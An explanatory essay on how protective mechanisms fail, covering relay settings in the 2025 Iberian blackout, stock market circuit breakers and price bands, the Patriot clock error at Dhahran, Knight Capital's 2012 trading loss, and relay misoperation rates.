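Between 11:04 and 11:09 that morning, the voltage rose quickly and two transformers supplying the railways tripped in Zaragoza, although the grid was within its limits. Red Eléctrica later described this as a possible prelude to the blackout. The panel recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected generator trip during normal operation, to find wrong settings before several of them cause trips at once.

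### Why load shedding couldn't save the grid

The automatic defenses in Spain and Portugal worked as designed, but they were designed for a shortage of generation. They did not act until the frequency fell below its normal 50 hertz, and by then the high voltage had disconnected many plants. At 49.5 hertz, relays in Spain disconnected about 2,000 megawatts of pumps at hydroelectric stations, and at 49.3 hertz they disconnected another 588 megawatts. They began disconnecting other customers at 49 hertz.

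This reduced the shortage but worsened the original problem of high voltage. With less demand, the lines carried less power and absorbed less reactive power, so the voltage rose and more plants tripped. Demand had to fall to correct the low frequency, but the lines had to stay loaded to limit the voltage.

The direct-current link to France also increased the shortage. Operators had set it to export a constant 1,000 megawatts to help stop the earlier swings, and it kept exporting that amount while Spain was disconnecting its own customers.

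More inertia wouldn't have prevented the collapse either, according to the panel's simulations. Inertia is the energy stored in spinning generators, which slows any change in frequency. It would have given the load-shedding relays slightly more time, but those relays were correcting frequency, which was the wrong quantity.

*Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report, states that the voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above normal for only 16 seconds. The overvoltage that blacked out two countries was therefore too short to count as a voltage violation under the European system for classifying incidents, which requires more than 30 seconds.

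### Correct operation and correct settings

A relay can follow its settings exactly and still do harm, so investigators have to judge the settings separately.

| Devices | Did they follow their settings? | Were the settings sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Relays on the lines to France, 2025 | Yes | Yes, they kept the collapse from spreading |
| Load-shedding relays, 2025 | Yes | They met the rules, but the rules covered only low frequency |
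| Zone 3 relays, 2003 | Yes | They reached too far to tolerate emergency load |
| Generators' low-voltage relays, 2003 | Apparently, though records are incomplete | Some were much too sensitive |
| Overvoltage relays at Spanish plants, 2025 | Apparently, though many causes are unknown | Many broke the rules or didn't suit the grid |

Checking settings against the rules could have found many of the wrong ones in Spain. It would have helped less in Ohio, where the relays worked as their owners intended and the weakness became clear only when engineers considered how many lines would respond to the same overload. Even in Spain, correct settings would have left some plants free to disconnect at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach. Correcting the relays and lowering the permitted voltage are both necessary, as the panel recommends.

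### The case for local protection

Even after a cascade, there are good reasons to let some relays disconnect equipment using only local measurements. Such a relay still works when a communications link fails, and it can act in a fraction of a second. It also doesn't require an accurate picture of the whole grid, which changes too fast during a cascade for anyone to have one.

Local protection also saves equipment that is hard to replace. Extreme frequencies can break turbine blades, and excessive current can melt conductors. A generator that disconnects in time can help restore the grid afterward. Spain's transmission grid was fully restored by about four the next morning, less than 16 hours after the collapse. In 2003, some American customers waited four days, but operators were able to use the surviving island in western New York as a base for restoring both New York and Ontario.

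Disconnecting a failing grid can protect the grids around it. When the lines between France and Spain disconnected in 2025, France lost only about 7 megawatts of demand and one nuclear unit, and the rest of Europe was almost unaffected. If the lines had stayed connected to keep Spain supplied, the French grid might have fallen out of step as well.

This defense is weak because a sensitive relay setting mostly benefits the relay's owner but puts the whole grid at risk. A plant owner who sets an overvoltage relay low protects expensive equipment and loses a little revenue when the relay disconnects the plant. If hundreds of owners do the same, their plants can all disconnect during the same disturbance.

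### System-wide schemes and their failures

A system-wide protection scheme uses information from one part of the grid to trigger an action in another. For instance, when an important line trips, it may disconnect a power station that would otherwise overload the remaining lines. Engineers work out the response beforehand by simulating the event.

Such a scheme can do things that no local relay can, but it may respond wrongly to an event its designers didn't simulate. In 2003, New Brunswick had one designed to respond to the loss of its main link to New England. During the cascade, the power surge triggered the scheme, which disconnected 380 megawatts of generation although the link was intact. The region that lost this generation was about to separate from the main grid and would then need to balance its own supply and demand.

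The task force also considered schemes that would deliberately split the grid to stop a surge, but concluded that they wouldn't have worked on 14 August. No measurement that day could have triggered the split in time, and the split could have caused swings as damaging as the surge. Red Eléctrica argues similarly that Spain's network is so interconnected that nobody could know in advance which substations a rise in voltage would affect, or whether the part left over after a split would have enough generation.

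Even simple schemes can become wrong as the grid changes. Load-shedding relays often disconnect an entire neighborhood, which used to remove only demand. But if the neighborhood generates more solar power than it uses, disconnecting it makes the shortage worse. According to Power Magazine, the panel suggests blocking the relay whenever power flows out of the neighborhood.

The best option for most devices is to decide locally, using centrally coordinated settings. PRC-023 does this for overloads, and the frequency steps do it for load shedding when generator owners respect them. Neither needs a working communications link during the emergency. A system-wide scheme makes more sense for a few events that engineers can identify with confidence and that local relays can't handle.

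Coordination wouldn't have been enough in Spain without more capacity to absorb reactive power. The panel recommends that plants respond to voltage instead of keeping a fixed power factor, and that grid operators automate their shunt reactors. The plants and reactors would act on local measurements, but each action would bring the voltage back toward normal and make the next relay less likely to trip.

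## What trading halts do to a market

A market, unlike a power grid, can stop for a few minutes without failing. A pause is safe if the harm to those affected doesn't grow while it lasts and there is a workable way to restart. Markets only partly meet the first condition, because people who trade with borrowed money still owe it during a halt. Markets have also sometimes lacked a workable way to restart. Traders who can see a halt coming may sell faster to get out before it starts.

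### Limits on the whole market

US exchanges decide whether to halt trading by comparing the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, with its closing value the day before. Traders usually call these halts circuit breakers.

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the 4 p.m. close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

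The 7 and 13 percent halts can each happen only once a day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator wrote at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how the rule works. A central computer receives a new index value every second. When the index crosses a limit, the computer sends a message, and the exchanges stop trading in more than 9,000 securities. The Chicago futures exchange, CME, isn't connected to this system, so its staff manually stop trading when they hear about the halt on a conference call. In March 2020 this took about a minute, during which traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts.

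The first US limits, set in 1988, were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, which were then 12 and 19 percent. By January 1997 the Dow had risen so much that 250 points was less than 4 percent. The exchanges raised the limits to 350 and 550 points, but the index kept rising. On 27 October 1997, a fall of only 4.54 percent halted trading for half an hour. The Dow fell another 200 points after trading resumed, and the second limit closed the market for the day. SEC staff concluded that the limits were much too low, and the exchanges replaced them with limits of 10, 20 and 30 percent.

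Those limits were too high to halt trading on 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes. Even a 10 percent fall wouldn't have caused a halt, because the rule didn't allow one for a fall of that size after 2:30. The exchanges then adopted the present limits and extended the hours in which a halt can occur. Utilities similarly adjust the sensitivity of their relays after an event shows that the setting was wrong.

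### Price bands for single securities

Some individual shares fell much further than the index. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) reports that from 2:40 to 3:00 p.m. that day, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40. Exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed. Some shares had sold for one cent and others for $100,000, because ordinary buyers and sellers had withdrawn and only placeholder orders remained.

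At about 2:45, CME's computers automatically stopped trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. The price stabilized when trading resumed, which suggests that even a short halt can give buyers time to return. But this was only one case. The halt also didn't stop the extreme trades in individual shares, which had no automatic halts.

The exchanges introduced such halts a month later. At first, a share stopped trading for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. In 2013 they began replacing this rule with price bands, which prevent trades too far from a reference price. The reference price is the average trade price over the previous five minutes, updated only when that average has moved by at least 1 percent. For most large companies' shares, the bands are 5 percent above and below the reference price. Less heavily traded and very low-priced securities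 have wider bands.

Suppose a share has a reference price of $100, so its bands are at $95 and $105.

1. A fund sells so many shares that it uses up all the buyers' orders down to $95. Shares are now on offer at $95, but the best remaining buyer will pay only $94.80, and the rule doesn't allow a trade at that price.
2. A 15-second waiting period begins. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95, or the sellers withdraw them, trading carries on.
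3. If neither happens, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute halt, which applies on every US exchange.
4. The listing exchange holds an auction. If it produces a price of $93, this becomes the new reference price, with bands at $88.35 and $97.65.

The waiting period, like the timer on a backup relay, gives a brief disturbance time to clear. SEC economists Moise and Flaherty found that most waiting periods ended without a halt. After a halt, the price tended to return inside the old bands, which suggests that a temporary shortage of orders, rather than news about the company, caused many halts.

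Halts were rarer in large companies' shares under the bands than under the earlier 10 percent rule, and more common in other securities. Cancelled trades, which the SEC economists used as a rough measure of trades at obviously wrong prices, didn't become rarer overall, so there is no sign that the bands prevented more errors.

Price bands limit how fast a price moves but not how far it can move in total. If a share falls steadily from $100 to $80 over an hour, its reference price follows it down and stays within two or three percent of the current price, so trading never halts. The index limits do measure the total fall since the day before. Both rules respond only to prices, so they can miss a firm whose faulty software is losing money through a flood of ordinary-looking trades, as Knight Capital's did in 2012.

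### Restarting with an auction

If an exchange simply switched trading back on after a halt, the first price would depend on whose order happened to arrive first. It therefore collects orders during the halt and looks for the price at which the most shares can change hands. For the share in the example, the orders might add up like this:

| Price | Shares buyers want at this price | Shares sellers offer at this price | Shares that can trade |
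|---|---|---|---|
| $95 | 20,000 | 90,000 | 20,000 |
| $94 | 45,000 | 75,000 | 45,000 |
| $93 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| $92 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Everyone who trades in the auction trades at $93. If the auction would set a price very far from the last one, some exchanges extend it and wait for more orders. The MWCB Working Group found that in March 2020, exchange-traded funds on exchanges with this feature were less likely to be halted again within half an hour of the restart.

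After an index halt, the exchanges have to restart thousands of securities. Each security reopens first on its listing exchange, and the other exchanges wait until they receive its new price bands. Since October 2020, CME has reopened its futures five minutes before shares can trade, which gives traders some idea of what the whole market is worth. In March 2020, every share in the S&P 500 had reopened within 15 minutes of the official end of each halt, so a 15-minute halt could keep a share closed for almost half an hour.

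The exchanges rehearse these steps several times a year. While preparing a test of a 20 percent fall, they discovered that they had different plans for opening the next morning and that their shared data system would have rejected some closing prices. No market had yet fallen far enough under the rule to reveal these problems, and the exchanges fixed them in 2020.

### More than 1,000 halts in one morning

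On 24 August 2015, price bands produced 1,278 halts in 471 securities, an average of almost three each. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share. At its lowest point that morning, the S&P 500 was down about 5 percent, but one of the largest funds tracking it was briefly down about a quarter.

Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, many shares opened late or stopped trading, so the firms couldn't tell exactly what the funds were worth or trade the shares to protect themselves. They bought less of the funds, whose prices fell until trading in the funds stopped too.

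The way the rule set the reference price made matters worse. If a security hadn't traded at the opening, the rule used the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $97, but the only buyer offers $60 and the only seller asks $100. The midpoint is $80, so under the 10 percent bands that applied at the opening, the fund can trade only between $72 and $88. If another buyer then offers $97, that trade can't happen, and the fund stops trading because its price is recovering.

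In 2016 the SEC approved a change that uses the previous day's closing price when there is no opening trade. This addresses the faulty reference price, but a fund can still become hard to value when trading in its holdings is halted individually. An index halt avoids this problem by stopping all trading at once.

### The magnet effect

A limit meant to contain a price move may instead push the price toward the limit. The finance researcher Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled this effect in the 1990s. *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, a review by the economist Lucy Ackert for the Government Office for Science, describes how traders who fear being trapped by a halt sell sooner. Their sales push the price closer to the limit, which gives other traders a reason to sell.

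Let c be the extra cost of selling at once instead of gradually, L the loss from being trapped by a halt, and q the probability that a halt comes first. Selling at once is better when

q > c / L

The probability depends on how close the limit is. If prices move at random and typically by s percentage points in the time the trader needs, the chance of reaching a limit d points below is roughly

q = 2Φ(−d/s)

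where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. Suppose that s is 2 points and c is 0.5 percent of the value of the shares. A 15-minute halt costs a trapped trader 1 percent, and closing for the day costs 5 percent. (All these figures are invented.) Traders then rush to sell when the chance of a 15-minute halt exceeds 50 percent, or when the chance of a closure exceeds 10 percent. The formula turns these into distances of about 1.3 points from a 15-minute halt and 3.3 points from a closure.

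China's rule set its two limits closer together than that larger distance. From 1 January 2016, a 5 percent fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. After the first halt, a further fall of 2 percentage points would close the market. In the example, the chance of that would be 32 percent, so traders would start rushing as soon as the market reopened. In the US, the index is 6 percentage points from the next limit after a 7 percent halt, and the chance of reaching it would be 0.3 percent.

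On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the Chinese index fell to the first limit and reached the second within ten minutes of reopening. On 7 January it reached the second limit about two minutes after reopening, and the trading day lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) suggests that investors rushed to sell because they feared they would be unable to later. That fits the speed of the second fall, but investors had other reasons to sell. The currency was weakening, and a temporary ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Chinese shares also fell much further in the weeks after the suspension. The rule probably sped up the selling on those two days, but it didn't cause the whole decline.

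In theory, halts can also help a market. Greenwald and Stein argued in 1991 that a sudden wave of selling keeps buyers away because they can't predict what price they will get. A halt followed by an auction reduces this uncertainty, so it may bring in people who want to buy at a low price. The magnet effect happens before trading stops and this benefit comes afterward, so the same halt could produce both.

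### The four halts of March 2020

The S&P 500 fell far enough to reach the 7 percent limit and halt trading four times in eight trading days as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. These were the first index halts in the US since 1997.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12.0% |
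| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt but never reached the 13 percent limit. If limits had a magnet effect, selling would speed up as prices approached them. The exchanges' Working Group took the declines as evidence against this effect at 7 or 13 percent, since prices settled at levels that had little to do with either limit. This is weak evidence about the 7 percent limit, because price movements after a halt don't show whether selling sped up before it. The absence of a rush toward 13 percent is more informative, especially on 16 March, when the index came within a percentage point of that limit.

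Three of the four halts also came too soon after the 9:30 opening to show much about how traders behave near a limit. Bad news had arrived overnight, and on 16 March trading lasted one second before the halt. The index approached the limit gradually only on 18 March, when it took about two hours.

### Comparing halts with no halts

Researchers have used several designs to study the effects of halts, and some of them had an interest in the answer. In the Working Group's review, the exchanges judged their own rule, with advice from large trading firms and fund managers. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, also studied these halts and summarized its study in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Guillaumie and colleagues had no exchange to defend, but they weren't complete outsiders, because they worked for or with the EU's market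 regulator, ESMA, which had issued guidelines on halts in 2017.

Another study of the March 2020 halts, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, uses difference-in-differences, a method that takes the change in a group affected by an event and subtracts the change in a comparison group. Ackert's review also describes a laboratory experiment she ran with two colleagues, in which people traded in small artificial markets with different rules.

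| Study | What it compares | After a halt | Before a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MWCB Working Group | Days with halts, January 2020 and other volatile days | Prices soon became steadier | No magnet effect |
| World Federation of Exchanges | The market before and after the March 2020 halts | Selling pressure eased | Traders held back |
| *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* | Difference-in-differences for the same halts | Prices at first less steady, but more buying of the worst-hit shares | Not reported |
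| Guillaumie and colleagues | European securities before and after halts in 2016 | Steadier prices, but a wider gap between buying and selling prices | Not reported |
| Laboratory experiment in Government Office for Science | Markets with a closure, a short halt or neither | Prices no closer to true value and no further from it | Trading sped up |

The studies' findings conflict most directly on whether prices are steadier after a halt. A simple before-and-after comparison is likely to favor halts, because they start when prices are moving unusually fast, and such movements tend to slow down even without a halt. The difference-in-differences study uses a method meant to remove this effect, and it found that prices were less steady just after reopening. But an index halt stops every US share at once, which leaves no US share that traded normally that day for comparison.

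The Working Group concluded that after the halts, price movements settled at levels similar to those of January 2020, before the sell-off. Its detailed analysis supports this only for exchange-traded funds. Other securities settled at levels typical of the volatile weeks around the halts, a much smaller improvement.

Researchers disagree about the magnet effect in March 2020 as well. Kodres writes in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that price falls seemed to accelerate toward the limit, and takes this as a sign of the effect. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Both could be right, because prices can also fall faster when buyers withdraw, even if nobody is selling more urgently. The laboratory experiment supports the idea that traders hurry, but this didn't move prices further from their true value.

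Researchers can't observe the same market on the same day without the halt. The closest natural comparison in March 2020 is the 11th, when the index fell 6.07 percent and didn't reach the limit. But one day with different news can't show what would have happened without halts on the four days when trading was halted. Laboratory experiments can run the same market under several rules, but they can't reproduce the fear of losing a pension or having to repay a large loan.

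European markets offer a partial substitute, because a share can stop trading on its main exchange while smaller ones stay open. Guillaumie and colleagues found that trading on the smaller exchanges mostly stopped too, as investors waited for the main exchange's auction to set a price. This makes it less likely that traders escape a halt by going elsewhere, and it means that keeping the smaller exchanges open does little for sellers who are stuck during a halt.

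Together, the studies give little reason to think that a 15-minute halt does lasting harm when the next limit is far away. They don't establish that such a halt brings prices closer to what shares are worth. Kodres gives a more practical reason to keep halts, which is that they give exchanges time to process a backlog of trades. They also give the clearing house, which guarantees that both sides of a trade pay, time to check which firms are in trouble.

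### Ten halts in South Korea

Halts have recently been more common outside the US. In April 2025, during a worldwide sell-off over American tariffs, Indonesia's exchange stopped trading for half an hour when its index opened about 9 percent lower. South Korea's exchange had halted its main market, the KOSPI, only six times before 2026, but on 6 November 2026 it halted trading there for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

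The Korean limits are index falls of 8, 15 and 20 percent. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that the index must stay below the first limit for more than a minute before trading stops. At the first two limits, trading stops for 20 minutes and a 10-minute auction follows. At the third, the market closes for the day. During a halt, investors can cancel orders but can't enter new ones, according to 뉴스토마토's *코스피, 7000선 붕괴…서킷브레이커 발동* (2026).

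The halt on 6 November began three minutes after the opening and followed a fall in American technology shares. The S&P 500 had closed 4.36 percent lower, its largest daily fall since April 2025 (日本時事新聞's *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安 下落率は2025年4月以来の大きさ* (2026)), but that was well short of the 7 percent fall that would have halted US trading.

Korean prices moved in different directions after the halts. The KOSPI reached the 8 percent limit on both 23 and 26 June, but ended the first day about 10 percent down and the second about 5 percent down (김 (2026), in *하루 만에 상승폭 다시 반납한 코스피… 올해만 5번째 서킷브레이커*). Someone who looked at only one of these days might blame the halt for the further fall on 23 June or credit it with the recovery on 26 June.

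The exchange also has a milder measure, called a sidecar, which restricts computer-driven trading in groups of shares for five minutes. Korea's two main markets had 101 sidecars in 2026 by 24 November, roughly one every two trading days (홍 (2026), in *벌써 101번째 사이드카 …‘미장’ 외국인 피리 소리에 ‘춤바람’ 난 ‘국장’*). Critics complain that sidecars distort prices and make investors nervous, while the exchange says they keep shocks in the futures market from spreading to shares (박 (2026), in *올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산*). The count doesn't prove either side right, because 2026 was unusually volatile. But an emergency measure probably needs a higher threshold, as the American limits did in 1997, if it takes effect every other day.

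### Debts that continue during a halt

A halt stops trading, but investors still have to repay what they borrowed. Suppose an investor owns shares worth $100 and owes a broker $65. The broker requires the shares to be worth at least 140 percent of the loan, or $91. If trading halts after an 8 percent fall, the shares are worth $92 and the investor still meets the requirement. If they reopen at $90, the investor has to add money, or the broker will sell the shares. A halt doesn't prevent many brokers from selling at once when trading resumes, which can push the price down again.

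South Korea's government addressed this problem separately. A few hours after the halt on 6 November, it announced that it would exempt brokers for three months from their duty to maintain such collateral ratios (송 (2026), in *증시 급락에 과도한 반대매매 막는다…“신용융자 담보비율 의무 3개월 면제”*). This gives investors time to find money or wait for a recovery, but brokers will lose more if prices keep falling and their customers can't repay.

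A short halt can give investors a few minutes to arrange payment of their debts and let the clearing house ask firms for more collateral, but a long halt can make debt problems much worse. After the crash of October 1987, Hong Kong closed its stock exchange for the rest of the week. When it reopened the following Monday, shares fell by a third in one day. Many investors couldn't pay what they owed on futures contracts, and the futures market needed a rescue.

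## Old code, wrong settings and hidden defects

The US exchanges had conflicting plans for reopening after a 20 percent fall, but the conflict did no harm before a test revealed it because nobody had needed to use the plans. Relay engineers call such a defect a hidden failure because it stays invisible until another event requires the device to operate. In *Enhancing Reliability of Power Protection Systems Economically in the Post-Restructuring Era*, Wang and Thorp describe how a fault on one line can expose a defective relay on a neighboring line, which may then disconnect that line as well.

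Many hidden failures begin as sound decisions. A relay's settings can become wrong when the grid changes, and code can become wrong when soldiers start using a weapon differently or when another programmer changes a part of the software it relies on. Because the code stays the same, nobody has an obvious reason to check it.

Other defects begin as mistakes during maintenance. Wang and Thorp cite a case from New York in April 1995, when someone had left shorting bars, metal links that connect terminals, on a relay's test block. The relay responded as if a breaker had jammed, opening several breakers at the Volney substation and disconnecting the line to the next substation. A short circuit then occurred at Volney. The relays there handled it correctly, but a relay at a third substation wrongly disconnected another line.

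Regular tests limit how long a defect can stay hidden. Suppose a device develops a defect every 50 years on average, and engineers test it every six years. A defect then stays hidden for about three years, so at any moment about 6 percent of such devices are defective. Yearly tests would reduce this to 1 percent. But a test finds a defect only if it reproduces the conditions that expose it. A test lasting a few hours would have missed the defect that disabled a Patriot battery in 1991.

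### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the nearby air base did not fire. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, the battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and its computer was looking for the missile in the wrong place.

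Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and to move often, running for only a few hours at each location. In the Gulf War, batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced missiles more than twice as fast as those aircraft. As with the automatic mode that Patriot took over from Safeguard, the Army was using software for a job its programmers hadn't planned for.

After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time since the last detection to predict where the missile would be at the next radar pulse. It then examined only the range gate, a small area around that position.

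The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut most of them off. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, works out that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), so each tenth of a second was too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. There are 3,600,000 tenths of a second in 100 hours, which gives a total error of

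3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ = 360,000/1,048,576 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

GAO lists how far this moved the range gate away from the missile:

| Hours running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 72 | 0.2472 s | 494 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

These distances imply a missile speed of 2,000 meters per second. Elsewhere, GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the last shift about 575 meters. Either shift was far too large for Patriot to track a Scud, which it could no longer do after about 20 hours of running.

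The slow clock explains only part of the failure, because an incomplete fix made the old rounding error dangerous. As Skeel points out, tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the computer underestimates both times by the same proportion, the errors almost cancel. For two pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be a millionth of a second. But during the Gulf deployment, programmers had added a more accurate way of converting the time, and they inserted it in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. After 100 hours, the computer was subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so it calculated 1.34 seconds between the pulses instead of one.

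### A warning without a number

The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. The evidence came from Israel because American commanders had decided not to attach data recorders to their Patriots, fearing the recorders might shut the system down.

| Date in February 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The Army's Patriot Project Office receives Israeli data showing that the range gate shifts by 20 percent after 8 hours |
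| 16 | The office releases corrected software |
| 21 | The office warns users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate |
| 25 | The Scud hits the barracks |
| 26 | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |

The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missiles Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) describes Army documents that date the software's arrival in Saudi Arabia to 24 February. Both dates can be right if the tape took two more days to reach Dhahran. GAO reports that the Army blamed the delay on arranging wartime transport.

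The crew could have avoided the failure without the new software by restarting the computer every few hours. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, which would have kept the error small. But the warning of 21 February didn't define a "very long" run time. The Israeli figure was a 20 percent shift in the gate after 8 hours. Because the error grew in proportion to time, the shift would reach 50 percent, the point at which Patriot lost track of a Scud, after 20 hours. The Project Office didn't make this calculation, and its officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for the error to matter.

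Ding's *Machine Failing* attributes the failure to a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors, and argues that improving the Army's own organization couldn't have prevented it. The first claim fits the evidence well, since the people maintaining the software didn't know how crews were using it. The second is less convincing, because the Project Office belonged to the Army and could have sent every crew a limit in hours. The soldiers might have died even with that limit, because Patriot's record against Scuds in that war was poor, and a battery that tracked the missile correctly could easily have missed it.

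### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a brokerage firm involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because one of its servers ran code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened.

The code was in a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. One of the router's old functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete.

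1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to an earlier part of the router's software. Power Peg now had nothing to stop it when an order was complete, but nobody tested it again.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote code for a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. This code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once activated the old function.
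4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked.
5. On 1 August, orders with the flag arrived. Seven servers handled them correctly, while the eighth started Power Peg and kept sending orders to the exchanges.

The first four steps caused no visible trouble. Deleting the old code, testing it in 2005, choosing a new flag or checking the eighth server would probably have prevented the loss.

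In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. For 37 companies, Knight's trades made up more than half of the trading volume and the share price moved by more than 10 percent, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

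From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on the warnings before the market opened at 9:30.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account collected trades from several sources, so the staff couldn't quickly find the cause. Their monitoring program showed positions but not the limits on them, gave no automatic alarm, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

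The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and new orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The defect was in the previous version, so restoring that version made the problem worse, although doing so is a sensible response to many software faults. Disconnecting the router first would have stopped the trading whatever the cause, but Knight had no procedure for when to do that. The delay cost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

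### What Rule 15c3-5 already required

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010 to make brokers control the risks of sending orders directly to exchanges. Its main requirements took effect in 2011.

| Requirement | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Controls that block orders beyond a preset limit on the firm's capital or credit | A $2 million limit on the account that filled up, with no link to the router |
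| Controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders | Checks before orders reached the router, but no adequate check on what left it |
| A written description of the controls | An incomplete one, which left out an important trading desk until July 2012 |
| Regular reviews of whether the controls work | Reviews that didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned |
| A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

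A limit that automatically blocked trading would have helped most. Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion. If they grew steadily, they increased by about $2.5 million a second and passed the account's $2 million limit almost at once. At that rate, even a hypothetical blocking limit of $200 million, set high to avoid stopping legitimate trades, would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds. Like a backup relay, such a limit works before anyone identifies what failed.

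Knight had also missed an earlier chance to find these gaps. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a step to a checklist, but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. When its compliance staff first assessed the firm against the rule, they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, a method that can't reveal a missing control.

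Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. This was the first time the SEC had enforced the rule (SEC, 2013). The rule described suitable controls, but a firm could go a year without them while believing it complied.

### How often relays get it wrong

Dhahran and Knight Capital show how hidden failures develop but not how common they are. Power grids provide the best routine evidence of these fields, because North American utilities examine ordinary relay operations as well as disasters. They count a misoperation when the protection for a piece of equipment fails to act, acts too slowly or acts when it shouldn't. The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by total operations.

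The figures for the western grid come from the *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) and the *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026), both published by the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which oversees reliability there. The figures for ReliabilityFirst, WECC's counterpart for the region from the Great Lakes to the mid-Atlantic coast, come from Teafatiller's *ReliabilityFirst 2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities*.

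| Grid and period | Operations | Misoperations | Rate | Due to incorrect settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western grid, 2024 | about 4,700 | 214 | 4.55% | 88 (41%) |
| ReliabilityFirst, 2024 | 1,843 | 133 | 7.22% | 23 (17%) |
| Western grid, last quarter of 2025 | 1,223 | 53 | 4.3% | 17 (32%) |

In the Midwest, the misoperation rate was nearly 6 percent in 2024, the lowest in six years, and Bernhagen expected a similar rate for 2025 (*Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*). A NERC working group planned to publish its first annual analysis of misoperations by the end of 2026, concentrating on incorrect settings and relay failures (Ndusorouwa, 2026, *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG*).

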